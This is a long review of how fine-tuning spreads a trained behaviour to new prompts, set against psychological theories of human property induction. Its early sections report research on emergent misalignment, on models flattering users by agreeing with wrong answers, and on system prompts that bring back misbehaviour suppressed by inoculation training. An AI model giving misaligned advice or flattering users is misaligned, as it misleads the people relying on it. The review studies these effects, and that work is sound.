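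They first found the main directions in which training had shifted the representations of the training prompts, then checked how well these directions could reproduce the shift for each test prompt. With 128 directions, the reproduced and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the prompt's last token. Some of this agreement may come from the training method, LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and so limits how representations can move.

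The researchers also measured how much each test prompt's representation overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. At layer 32 of 64, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how well the shift could be reproduced. Overlap with random directions accounted for about 3%. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts accounted for 26%. Averaging the representations over all of a prompt's tokens lowered the figures to 25% at layer 32 and 18% at the last layer.

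Prompts that start out similar therefore move in similar ways, at least in the middle of the model. But Zhang and colleagues did not test whether prompts with more overlap also got more harmful answers. In a separate analysis, they predicted harm after training from a question's earlier hidden representation, and their predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation. These predictions used no information about the training prompts, so they may have reflected which questions are easy to answer badly. In support of this, harm ratings after fine-tuning correlated at about 0.3 with those of the original pre-trained model.

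### Which system prompts bring a behaviour back?

To limit emergent misalignment, developers can train a model with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that openly asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the prompt afterwards. The model often behaves well by default, but other system prompts can bring the bad behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues found that even a prompt with the opposite meaning can do this. Models trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character sometimes showed the trained persona when told never to adopt one. Editing a fact in a model can affect the fact's negation in the same way.

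In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts would do this. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights on five sets of bad advice, always with the same system prompt, and tested them with 18 system prompts. In a second experiment, they trained the models to answer in capital letters and tested 20 prompts.

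For each system prompt, the researchers took the hidden representation just before the model's reply and measured its cosine similarity to the average representation for the training examples. They used one set of questions to measure similarity and another to measure behaviour, so the correlation couldn't come from the content of particular questions. For comparison, they used a separate model to measure how similar the system prompts were as texts. The table gives the rank correlation between each similarity measure and how often the behaviour returned.

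| Behaviour | Model | Layer | Hidden similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7B | 16 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14B | 32 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 27 | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 47 | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity may have failed for capital letters because the test included prompts such as "Do not write in uppercase", which resemble the training prompt but ask for the opposite.

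These correlations probably overstate how well similarity predicts spread. Kwon and colleagues measured similarity in the fine-tuned models, where training may already have made the prompts that elicit the behaviour more similar to each other. They also chose the layers with the highest correlations in a sweep. They measured how often the behaviour occurred after training rather than how much training changed that rate, and most models will write in capital letters when a prompt asks for them, even without this training. They describe their results as correlational.

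Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, avoided the first problem by measuring similarity before training. They trained 120 models, covering two base models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and agreeing with users' wrong answers. They measured the distance between each training prompt's average hidden representation and that of the model's default prompt. The greater the distance, the more the behaviour stayed confined to the training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

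To test whether similarity between prompts causes the spread, the researchers first trained a model to respond under a "playful" system prompt as it would under the default one. This reduced the distance between the two prompts from 0.022 to 0.001, and behaviours later trained under the playful prompt spread more to other prompts. For example, the gap in agreement with wrong answers between the playful prompt and other prompts fell from 26.0 points to 5.6.

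Zhao and colleagues conclude that all contexts share a default persona, and that training on prompts near the default prompt changes it. But if the default prompt lies in the middle of the other prompts, a training prompt close to it will also be close to most of them. Similarity between pairs of prompts could then produce the same pattern without a shared persona.

### Training on reactions to everyday events

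Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the case that similarity predicts least well, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on about 340 short reactions to events such as a late bus. The reactions in each training set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

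The researchers then gave the models questions about other kinds of judgement, including how to cope with a situation, what to notice in it and why it happened. Each question had six possible replies, one for each belief, and the model's choice was the reply with the highest average log probability per token. Models chose the trained belief 16.7% of the time before training and 14 to 24 percentage points more often afterwards. The increase was about as large as for immediate reactions, the kind of judgement used in training.

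Several controls rule out simple explanations:

- **Fine-tuning itself.** In three models, training on neutral replies to the same events did not produce the shift.
- **Giveaway sentences.** Sentences that revealed the belief less clearly spread in the same proportion, although the overall effect was smaller.
- **A positive or negative tone.** Among choices with the same tone as the trained belief, models picked the belief itself 46% to 52% of the time, where chance would give 33%.
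- **Similar text.** The effect of the trained belief remained in nine of the ten models after the researchers allowed for the similarity in meaning between the test replies and the training text.

The last control weakens the case for similarity but doesn't settle the question, because Wu and colleagues measured text similarity with a separate model. The results for capital letters show that hidden similarity can predict behaviour even when text similarity does not. Similarity to the training text also made some difference. When test items were ranked by how much more the correct reply resembled the training text than the alternatives did, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B was 39 points for the top third and 15 points for the bottom third.

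To test whether the change depended on the situation, the researchers subtracted the score that each reply received after the bare prompt "Say something". The shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. This suggests that training had mostly made certain replies more likely in any situation, much as a bias raises the answer for every item.

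The way the training sentences appeared also affected the size of the shift, in percentage points:

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The models learned the sentences about equally well in all four forms. Wu and colleagues think the effect is strongest when the model produces the reactions as its own. But the test also asked for the model's own replies in a conversation, so the form with the largest effect was the one most like the test.

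The team reports that the spread requires the reactions to come from one belief. Replacing some of them with reactions from another belief made the shift less specific than replacing them with neutral replies did. Part of this difference comes from the measure of specificity, which subtracts the shift towards the other beliefs. Training on another belief raises the amount subtracted, even if the first belief spreads just as far.

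### Similar prompts or a shared trait?

Similarity between prompts cannot determine the direction in which an attitude changes. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The models' views on crime, the environment and cultural taste mostly moved in the same political direction as the training answers. Both versions used the same questions, so their training prompts were equally similar to the test prompts, and the direction must come from what the model associates with the answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training models to support sports teams from particular regions also shifted their political views, although those prompts have even less in common with the test questions.

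Some evidence suggests that models use some of the same components for many topics. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) found some neurons that affected a model's stance on several political topics and others that affected only one. Inhibiting 5% of neurons limited the spread between topics. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention-head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined.

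But some evidence doesn't fit the idea of a single "misaligned" trait. Li and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden representations that separated misaligned from aligned answers. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

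Similarity and a shared trait probably both contribute to the spread through the same process. In the tangent kernel, a component that many prompts share adds to the overlap between all of them, just as the number marking robins and penguins as birds added to their dot product. The behaviour spreads almost everywhere if that component is large, but the remaining similarity between particular prompts matters more if it is small.

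The balance seems to differ between behaviours. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one subject area, then measured how often they did so in others. The paper converted these rates to a scale on which equal steps are equal shifts along a bell curve. For each pair of subjects, results from different models and training settings fell close to a single straight line. If the line's slope were 0.5, raising the rate in the trained subject from 16% to 84% could raise it from 7% to 31% in the other. A constant kernel predicts a similar line for log odds, with a slope equal to the share of the change that reaches the other subject.

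Flattery spread almost completely, appearing at nearly the same rate in trained and untrained subjects. Unsafe advice spread less, by an amount that depended on the two subjects, and it spread less still when the researchers trained only late layers. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Restricting training to late layers made little difference to the spread of flattery.

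## What do theories of human inductive reasoning predict?

Similarity predicts much, but not all, of how far a property or behaviour spreads in a network. Decades ago, psychologists found the same for property induction in people, and they proposed rival theories to explain both the effects of similarity and the exceptions.

### The main findings from people

Rips started this line of research in 1975. He told participants that all members of one species on a small island had a new contagious disease, and asked what proportion of another species would have it. *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000) reviews the next 25 years of experiments, including those of Osherson and colleagues. The table gives examples of the main findings, with an arrow from the premise items to the target.

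| Finding | Stronger inference | Weaker inference |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of premise and target | Robins → sparrows | Robins → geese |
| Typicality of the premise | Robins → geese | Geese → robins |
| Diversity of the premises | Chimps, squirrels → horses | Chimps, gorillas → horses |
| Monotonicity (more premises help) | Crows, robins → sparrows | Crows → sparrows |
| Exception: a premise from another category | Flies → bees | Flies, orangutans → bees |
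| Exception: a second premise much like the first | Brown bears → buffalo | Brown bears, grizzly bears → buffalo |
| Kind of property: anatomy | Chickens → hawks | Tigers → hawks |
| Kind of property: feeding | Tigers → hawks | Chickens → hawks |

In Rips's data, similarity and the typicality of the premise had separate effects. Overall, people generalised a disease more strongly from bluejays than from geese, which are less typical birds. The typicality of the target made no difference. People therefore generalise a property more readily from robins to geese than from geese to robins, even though the similarity is the same in both directions.

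The last two rows come from an experiment by Heit and Rubinstein in 1994. When the property was a liver with two chambers, people extended it to hawks more readily from chickens than from tigers. When it was a preference for feeding at night, they extended it more readily from tigers, presumably because tigers and hawks both hunt. Smith, Shafir and Osherson found that people were more willing to believe that German shepherds can bite through barbed wire if poodles can than if Dobermans can, even though German shepherds are more similar to Dobermans.

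The diversity effect is less well established than the other findings. When American students learned that lions had a property and had to find out whether all mammals did, they preferred to test goats next rather than leopards. But Itzaj Maya adults in Guatemala did not favour diverse premises when the property was a disease. One, told that two kinds of tall palm had the disease, reasoned that it would easily reach the shorter palms below. The same group did favour diversity when choosing corn cobs to inspect from several bags. A large study by Han and colleagues in 2024 found no diversity effect for birds or vehicles, and a reversed one for mammals. The lack of a diversity effect may therefore not make a network any less human-like.

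The second exception in the table also appears when people learn names. Adults who see one green pepper called a "fep" mostly extend the name to other peppers. After seeing three green peppers called feps, they extend it only to green ones. Giallanza, Rogers and Cohen point out in *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control, Part 2* that similarity alone can hardly explain this, because a red pepper is about as similar to three green peppers as it is to one.

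### Shepard's law

Shepard proposed in 1987 that the chance of extending a property falls exponentially with distance in "psychological space", where people represent similar things as nearby points:

generalisation = e^(−*d*)

Shepard's curve, e^(−*d*), gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. He derived it by working out what an ideal learner should infer if items lie along a line and the property holds for every item within some interval. The learner knows that the interval includes the premise item, but not where it starts or how long it is. If its length is *L* and every position that includes the premise item is equally likely, it also includes an item at distance *d* with probability 1 − *d*/*L*, or 0 if *L* is less than *d*. The learner averages this probability over all possible lengths. If the lengths follow the probability density *L*e^(−*L*), the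 average is exactly e^(−*d*), and many other assumptions about the lengths give a similar curve.

Most early tests used small sets of simple stimuli, such as colours or Morse code signals. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They analysed 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were, and collected 390,819 new judgements by asking 2,406 people questions such as how likely one animal was to have "enzyme X132" if another had it. They used each set of judgements to place the pictures in a four-dimensional space, then compared how well several curves fit the data. The table gives the share of variation that two of the curves explained.

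| Pictures | Similarity, exponential | Similarity, straight line | Enzyme, exponential | Enzyme, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Fruits | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Vegetables | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

A much more flexible curve never did better than the exponential by more than 0.01. But the exponential clearly does better than a straight line only on the similarity ratings. On the enzyme questions, which test property induction, its advantage is only about 0.02. Noise explains some of the low figures. When Marjieh and colleagues split the enzyme ratings for vegetables into random halves, the halves correlated at only 0.19.

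The test checks only the shape of the curve, because the method for building the space already assumes that similarity falls with distance. The team also averaged the two directions of each pair, which removes any asymmetry like the one between robins and geese. Shepard's law in this simple form has no term for such asymmetries, for a second premise or for the kind of property, so it can't explain the findings about these on its own.

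Shepard's law predicts that generalisation drops most sharply near the trained item, so a curve that started flat and then steepened would count against it. The network in which only the readout changes produces such a curve if all its hidden vectors have the same length *r*. Saxe and colleagues' formula then becomes 1 − *d*²/(2*r*²), where *d* is the distance between the two items' hidden vectors, so near neighbours would receive almost the whole property. This conflicts with Shepard's law only if distances in the hidden layer match psychological distances.

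### Similarity and coverage

Osherson and colleagues added a second term to similarity. In their similarity-coverage model, the strength of an inference is

α × (target's similarity to the closest premise) + (1 − α) × coverage

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. To find the coverage, one takes the smallest category that includes all the premises and the target, finds each member's similarity to its closest premise, and averages the results.

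Suppose there are only four mammals. Horse and cow have a similarity of 0.9, mouse and seal 0.5, and every other pair 0.3. Each animal has a similarity of 1 to itself.

| Premises | Horse | Cow | Mouse | Seal | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, cow | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Horse, mouse | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

A property shared by horses and mice therefore better supports a conclusion about all mammals than one shared by horses and cows, because cows are too similar to horses to add much evidence.

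The same calculation predicts the typicality effect. The horse alone covers 0.625 of the category and the mouse alone covers 0.525, so an inference from horse to mouse is stronger than one from mouse to horse, even though their similarity is the same in both directions. Adding a premise about orangutans to one about flies weakens a conclusion about bees, because the smallest category that includes all the items grows from insects to animals, and flies and orangutans cover animals poorly.

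Within a category, though, the model predicts that adding a premise never weakens an argument. Both terms use the closest premise, so another premise can only raise them or leave them unchanged. The results for grizzly bears and green peppers count against this prediction. The experiment with livers and night feeding also counts against the model, because the model uses the same similarities for every property.

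Even the diversity effect is less certain than the example suggests. When Giallanza and colleagues generated arguments at random from a large set of everyday concepts, the model rated those with more diverse premises as weaker, possibly because premises far from each other also tend to be far from the target, which lowers the similarity term. The researchers tried to limit this problem by using only typical items, but the reversal remained.

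### Sloman's feature-based model

Sloman's model of 1993 removes the category and the coverage term and keeps only features. It is a small network with one input unit for each feature and one output unit for the new property. As *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction* describes it, training first connects the premise's features to the property. The target's features then activate the property to some degree, and this activation is the strength of the inference. For one premise *P* and a target *C*, with feature vectors **f**,

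strength = **f**(*P*)·**f**(*C*) / ‖**f**(*C*)‖²

If every feature is either present (1) or absent (0), the strength of an inference is the share of the target's features that the premise also has. Suppose someone knows 12 features of robins and 8 of geese, 6 of them shared. The inference from robins to geese has strength 6/8, or 0.75, and the reverse has strength 6/12, or 0.50. The direction of this asymmetry matches the human finding if people know more about typical birds.

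Saxe and colleagues' formula has the same dot product in the numerator but divides by the squared length of the premise's vector instead of the target's. With these feature vectors, it would give 0.50 from robins to geese and 0.75 from geese to robins, whereas people generalise more from robins to geese. Researchers could therefore use a test of asymmetry in a fine-tuned model as evidence about which rule the model follows, provided they also measured the lengths of its hidden vectors.

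In Sloman's model, diverse premises help because they connect more features to the property, while a premise similar to an earlier one mostly repeats existing connections. The model also predicts an exception, which Sloman found in people's judgements. People thought a property shared by foxes and deer was more likely to hold for weasels than one shared by foxes and rhinos, even though foxes and rhinos are the more diverse pair. In the model, this happens because rhinos share so few features with weasels that they add almost no support for the conclusion.

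The readout-only network treats diversity in much the same way. In the same four-mammal example, the vectors have length one, so the similarities are dot products. Training on the horse and cow until both answers reach 1 gives an average answer of 0.66 over all four animals, while training on the horse and mouse gives 0.88. These averages are close to the coverages of 0.65 and 0.85, although nothing in the network represents the category of mammals. Training on the horse alone already brings the answer for cows to 0.9, so adding the cow sentence changes the weights very little.

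The evidence on Sloman's model is mixed. In *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum report that it fitted two of Osherson and colleagues' datasets significantly worse than the similarity-coverage model did. Giallanza and colleagues tested a more recent version, which uses the cosine between feature vectors, on 1,067 arguments from five experiments, and found that it did about as well as the similarity-coverage model.

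Typicality is a clearer problem for Sloman's model. If two premises share equally many features with the target, the model gives them the same strength, but Rips found that the more typical one is stronger. As Heit notes, the model also seems to predict an effect of the target's typicality, which Rips did not find. Giallanza and colleagues do list such an effect as a finding, and their example is that crows and ravens support a conclusion about robins better than one about penguins. But penguins are also less similar to crows and ravens than robins are, so the example does not separate typicality from similarity. Like the similarity-coverage model, Sloman's cannot treat livers and night feeding differently.

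### Bayesian accounts and the size principle

Bayesian accounts treat property induction as working out which group of things has the property. Each possible group is a hypothesis *h*. The learner starts with a prior probability for every hypothesis, updates it on the premises, and adds up the results for the hypotheses that include the target:

*P*(*h* | premises) ∝ *P*(*h*) × *P*(premises | *h*)

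*P*(target has the property | premises) = sum of *P*(*h* | premises) over every *h* that includes the target

Heit's 1998 Bayesian model bases its priors on familiar properties. Suppose someone gives a new property a 0.70 chance of belonging to both cows and sheep, 0.05 to cows only, 0.05 to sheep only, and 0.20 to neither. The chance that sheep have it is initially 0.75. Learning that cows have it rules out "sheep only" and "neither", so the chance for sheep rises to 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. Similarity matters because similar animals share many known properties, which raises the prior for "both".

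Tenenbaum and Griffiths added an assumption about how the examples arise. If they are a random sample from the group that has the property, then *n* examples have the probability

*P*(premises | *h*) = 1/|*h*|ⁿ

where |*h*| is the number of things in the group. If the group does not include all the examples, the probability is 0. This is the size principle. Smaller groups that fit the examples get more weight, and their advantage grows with every further example.

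The table applies this to the green peppers, with invented sizes and priors. The priors favour "all peppers" because people often name things at that level.

| What "fep" might mean | Kinds included | Prior | After one green pepper | After three green peppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green pepper | 2 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Any pepper | 6 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Any vegetable | 24 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

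The chance that a red pepper is a fep is the sum of the last two rows. It falls from 0.69 after one example to 0.18 after three, because three random examples would be unlikely to all be green if the name applied to all peppers.

The same principle predicts the diversity effect, in which more varied examples support a broader generalisation. Suppose that the property belongs either to only horses and cows or to all four mammals, with equal prior probability. After examples of a horse and a cow, the probability that all four mammals have the property is only 0.2, because the smaller group also fits the examples and is four times as probable. After examples of a horse and a mouse, that probability is 1, since the smaller group doesn't include mice.

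Sanjana and Tenenbaum tested the size principle by varying only the number of examples. Their 24 participants imagined training as vets and judged whether horses could catch a disease found in other animals. They thought it less likely after three cases in chimps than after one, and the same was true for the other four animals tested. The similarity-coverage model predicts no difference. But the effect was small, and Sanjana and Tenenbaum describe the Bayesian model's advantage across all their data as moderate.

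In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) looked for the principle in similarity ratings. If each shared feature counts as a hypothesis, a feature that few things have should add more to similarity than a common one. They estimated each feature's weight from people's ratings and compared it with the number of items that had the feature. The correlation between the logarithms of these two quantities averaged −0.43 across 15 categories, such as birds and tools, and was about −0.42 for photographs. These negative correlations fit the principle, but the relationship varied a lot between similar datasets, and Peterson and Griffiths could not explain why. They also note Navarro and Perfors's argument that such a pattern could arise without random sampling, which makes it weaker evidence for Tenenbaum and Griffiths's explanation.

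Sanjana and Tenenbaum took their hypotheses from a tree that grouped ten mammals by people's similarity ratings. The hypotheses were the tree's 19 groups and combinations of two or three of them. They needed the combinations because, with single groups alone, knowing that cows and squirrels have a property supports the conclusion that horses have it only as much as knowing that chimps and squirrels do. In both cases, only a large group includes the two examples. Trees based on evolutionary history or on how words occur together in text predicted people's judgements much worse.

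Different kinds of property may need different structures. Kemp and Tenenbaum used a tree for anatomical properties, a food web for diseases and a single scale, such as strength, for properties like biting through barbed wire. If a poodle can bite through wire, little strength is necessary, so German shepherds can probably do it too. Coley, Tenenbaum and colleagues likewise modelled people's intuitive theories as random processes operating on such structures.

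This flexibility is also the main objection to Bayesian accounts, which could fit almost any result if their priors can be chosen freely. Sanjana and Tenenbaum themselves say that Heit's version makes no quantitative predictions without a way to set its priors. The size principle is easier to test. If people know that someone picked the three green peppers from a shelf with nothing else on it, the examples are not random, so people should narrow the meaning of "fep" less. The explanation would be wrong if they narrowed it just as much.

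Osherson and colleagues found an error that counts against the idea that people compute these probabilities correctly. People consider the inference from robins to all birds stronger than the inference from robins to ostriches. If all birds have the property, ostriches do too, so the first conclusion cannot be more probable than the second. Judging by similarity could produce this error, because robins resemble the typical bird more than they resemble an ostrich.

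### Networks in which context changes similarity

Rogers and McClelland explained induction differently in their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*. Their network learned about plants and animals from two inputs, an item and a kind of relation, such as "can" or "has". At different points in training, they taught the network that a maple had a made-up property, changing only the weights to the new output, and tested whether the property spread to other items. Early in training, it spread in much the same way for every relation. Later, the pattern depended on the relation, because the network had learned to represent the same items differently depending on whether the question was about what they can do or what parts they have. Protopapas later built a model based on this network that reproduced most of ten findings about induction, including diversity.

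Such a network could in principle treat livers and night feeding differently, but it has to receive the kind of relation as an input. Nobody tells people that colour matters after they see three green peppers. Giallanza and colleagues therefore built a network that infers the context from the premises, in three steps:

1. It converts each premise into a vector and averages the vectors.
2. A context layer uses the average to estimate which feature the premises share that matters here.
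3. A further layer combines this context with the target's vector, and the network answers whether the target belongs with the premises.

The network was trained on people's judgements of which of 385 features each of 293 everyday things had. In each of 500,000 rounds, it was given two things that shared a randomly chosen feature, such as being found in zoos. It had to name the feature and decide whether two other things also had it. A zebra and an elephant might be examples of zoo animals in one round and of mammals in another, so the network had to learn how likely each context was.

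This training teaches the network something like the size principle. If two items are drawn at random, a particular pair comes up on average once in every 10 draws from a group of five, but only once in 1,225 draws from a group of 50. Seeing two kinds of bear is therefore much stronger evidence that the context is about bears than that it is about animals.

The model addresses the objection that similarity is too rigid by letting distances change with the context, while inferences still follow similarity. Three kinds of green pepper suggest a context in which colour matters, so a red pepper is no longer close to them. Giallanza and colleagues tested the same idea with arguments like the one about bears and buffalo. Adding a second premise close to the first and far from the target weakened the inference in their model, but not in the similarity-coverage or feature-based models. Their model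 showed no overall diversity effect. An extra premise from another category weakened its inferences only when the first premise and the target were already similar.

Two new experiments gave the model more support. In the first, people chose between an inference from robins to bees and one from robins and spiders to bees. Spiders resemble bees more than robins do, so models with fixed similarities predict that people will prefer the inference that includes spiders. But robins and bees can both fly, and adding spiders makes flight seem irrelevant. The typical participant chose the single-premise inference, as the context model predicted, 85% of the time. The researchers used only pairs for which their model predicted a preference for one premise and its rivals predicted a preference for two, so the experiment does not show which model is right when these predictions are reversed.

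In the second experiment, participants were told that an unknown category included two things, such as sparrows and aeroplanes, and chose whether bats or penguins were more likely to belong. The typical participant chose the option that shared a feature with both examples (here bats, which fly) over the option from the same taxonomic category as one of them (penguins, which are birds) 84% of the time.

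The model's design causes two weaknesses. Its input includes the items but not the property, so it must make the same predictions about livers as about night feeding. The average of three identical vectors is also the same as one of them, so three chimps should have exactly the same effect as one, but Sanjana and Tenenbaum's participants treated three chimps differently from one.

### Where the predictions differ

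The table compares the accounts on four changes to an argument. The Bayesian predictions assume the size principle and groups from a single tree, except in the last row. The last column shows the readout-only network, trained until the answer for every premise reaches 1.

| Change | Similarity-coverage | Feature-based | Bayesian | Context model | Readout-only network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding orangutans to flies → bees | Weaker | No weaker | No weaker | Weaker if flies and bees are similar enough | Depends on the similarities |
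| Adding grizzly bears to brown bears → buffalo | No weaker | No weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker if grizzlies are clearly less like buffalo |
| Three chimps instead of one → horses | No change | No change | Weaker | No change | No change |
| Asking about feeding instead of anatomy | No change | No change | Changes if the priors differ | No change | No change |

The result for bears is weaker evidence for the context model than it seems. A network with completely fixed similarities could also have shown the effect, because Giallanza and colleagues chose second premises that were close to the first and far from the target. Suppose the two bears have a similarity of 0.9, and buffalo have a similarity of 0.3 to brown bears and 0.2 to grizzlies. In the readout-only network, the answer for buffalo then falls from 0.30 after training on brown bears to 0.26 after training on both.

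Repeating an example distinguishes the Bayesian account from the others more clearly. Researchers could fine-tune a model to learn that one chimp has a disease, or that three different chimps do, and stop when it assigns the same probability to the chimps having the disease in both cases. The size principle predicts that the model should then assign a lower probability to horses having the disease after three chimps than after one.

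## Do networks extend properties as people do?

Some patterns in human induction can arise without reasoning about evidence. In the simple network where only the readout changes, a property taught on diverse animals spreads further than one taught on similar animals. The same algebra predicts how the network should respond to other changes that affect people's judgements. The predictions in the next part come from applying this algebra to invented similarities, not from an experiment.

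### What the readout-only network predicts

Suppose two premise items have hidden vectors of length one and a similarity of *s*. The smallest readout that brings both answers to 1 is the sum of the two vectors divided by 1 + *s*. The answer for another item *j* is then

answer for *j* = (similarity of *j* to premise 1 + similarity of *j* to premise 2) / (1 + *s*)

For any number of premises and vectors of any length, the rule is *f*ⱼ = **k**ⱼ**K**⁻¹**1**, where **K** is the table of dot products between the premises, **k**ⱼ is the row of dot products between item *j* and the premises, and **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying by **K**⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the premises, so two near-duplicates count for little more than one.

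In the earlier example with four mammals, horse and cow had a similarity of 0.9, mouse and seal 0.5, and every other pair 0.3. The rule gives these answers:

| Premises | Horse | Cow | Mouse | Seal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, cow | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Horse, mouse | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The network produces this diversity effect without a coverage term, but the effect is smaller when all the hidden vectors share a component. Adding 1 to every dot product, as a trainable bias does, raises the averages to 0.83 and 0.95, which roughly halves the difference between them.

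People sometimes become less confident after learning an extra premise. For the network, the effect of adding a premise *p* is

change for *j* = (1 − earlier answer for *p*) × (leftover similarity of *j* and *p*) / (leftover similarity of *p* with itself)

The leftover similarity is what remains of a dot product after removing the part that the earlier premises explain. If there is one earlier premise *e*, and all vectors have length one, the leftover similarity of *j* and *p* is

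similarity(*j*, *p*) − similarity(*j*, *e*) × similarity(*e*, *p*)

The divisor is always positive, so as long as the answer for *p* was below 1 before the network learned about it, the answer for *j* can fall only if their leftover similarity is negative.

In the bear and buffalo example, the leftover similarity was 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.07, so learning about grizzly bears lowered the answer for buffalo. If the similarity between grizzlies and buffalo had been above 0.27, the answer would have risen.

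Adding orangutans to flies as a premise should usually raise a network's answer for bees, though it lowers people's. Suppose flies and bees have a similarity of 0.8, and orangutans have a similarity of 0.2 to both. After subtracting the part that flies account for, the similarity of bees and orangutans is 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the answer for bees rises from 0.80 to 0.83. A new premise that is equally similar to the first premise and the target always raises the answer if that similarity is positive.

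People are less willing to call a red pepper a "fep" after seeing three green peppers given that name than after seeing one. The network's output for the red pepper instead rises slightly. If the red pepper has a similarity of 0.5 to each green pepper, and the green peppers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, the output is 0.50 after training on one green pepper and 0.54 after training on all three.

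The typicality effect depends on the lengths of the vectors. After training on one bird, the network's average answer over all birds is the dot product of that bird's vector with the average bird vector, divided by the squared length of the trained bird's vector.

| Premise | Length | Cosine with the average bird | Average answer after one small step | Average answer after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
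| Robin | 4 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Penguin | 3 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

If both vectors had length 3, full training would give 0.90 for the robin and 0.70 for the penguin, the order found in people. The robin's longer vector reverses that order at full training because learning the robin fact takes a smaller change to the readout. But after one training step with the same learning rate of 0.01, the robin has the larger effect. An experiment could therefore find a human-like typicality effect or its reverse, depending on when training stops.

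The same rules apply to fine-tuning a whole model if its tangent kernel stays fixed, training minimises squared error, and the calculation accounts for the model's initial outputs. The rules predict that networks should resemble people in the effects of similarity and diversity, but usually not in cases where people treat an extra premise as a reason to doubt the conclusion.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

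In the closest comparisons between language models and people, the models were given the premises in a prompt, with no training. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2022), in *Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models*, told GPT-3 that some animals had "property P" and asked whether another animal, or all mammals, had it too. They measured the strength of the argument by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

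GPT-3 showed six of 11 human patterns to some degree, including the effects of similarity and typicality, but no diversity effect. Its scores correlated moderately with people's rankings of 36 arguments about horses, but hardly at all with their rankings of 45 arguments about all mammals. Both sets of rankings came from a 1990 study by Osherson and colleagues.

To test whether the problem lay in GPT-3's representations, the team took vectors for the animals from a service built on GPT-3 and used the cosine similarities between them as input to the similarity-coverage model.

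| Source of the similarities | Correlation with people, arguments about horses | Correlation with people, arguments about all mammals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's vectors | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| People's ratings | 0.95 | 0.87 |

GPT-3's vectors therefore contained most of the information needed for the arguments about horses, although its own answers did not use it well. Fine-tuning may spread a property directly through the similarity of hidden representations, so a fine-tuned model could match people better than the same model does when prompted. However, the coverage rule came from outside GPT-3, and a fine-tuned model would also need a source for it. The calculation with horses and mice shows one possible source.

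*Inductive reasoning in minds and machines* (2024), by Sudeep Bhatia, developed this combination further by feeding representations from language models into psychological theories of induction. The combined models reproduced several of the main human findings. They also gave human-like responses to arguments about thousands of common categories and properties, whereas most earlier theories could handle only small sets of items. According to Giallanza and colleagues, the best of these models used similarity alone, taken from a language model trained on lists of features that people had written. This supports similarity as a theory of human judgement, but it doesn't show that language models reason this way, because the psychological theory supplied the rule for turning similarities into judgements.

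Han's team also tested the first GPT model and four sizes of GPT-2. They found no consistent improvement from the smallest of these models to GPT-3, and saw no reason to think that greater size alone would help. GPT-4 later did much better. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), Han, Ransom and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 110 people which of two arguments about mammals, birds or vehicles was stronger. They used 792 pairs of arguments, 24 for each combination of pattern and item type. The table gives the number of item types, out of three, for which there was a significant preference in the direction that the similarity-coverage model predicts.

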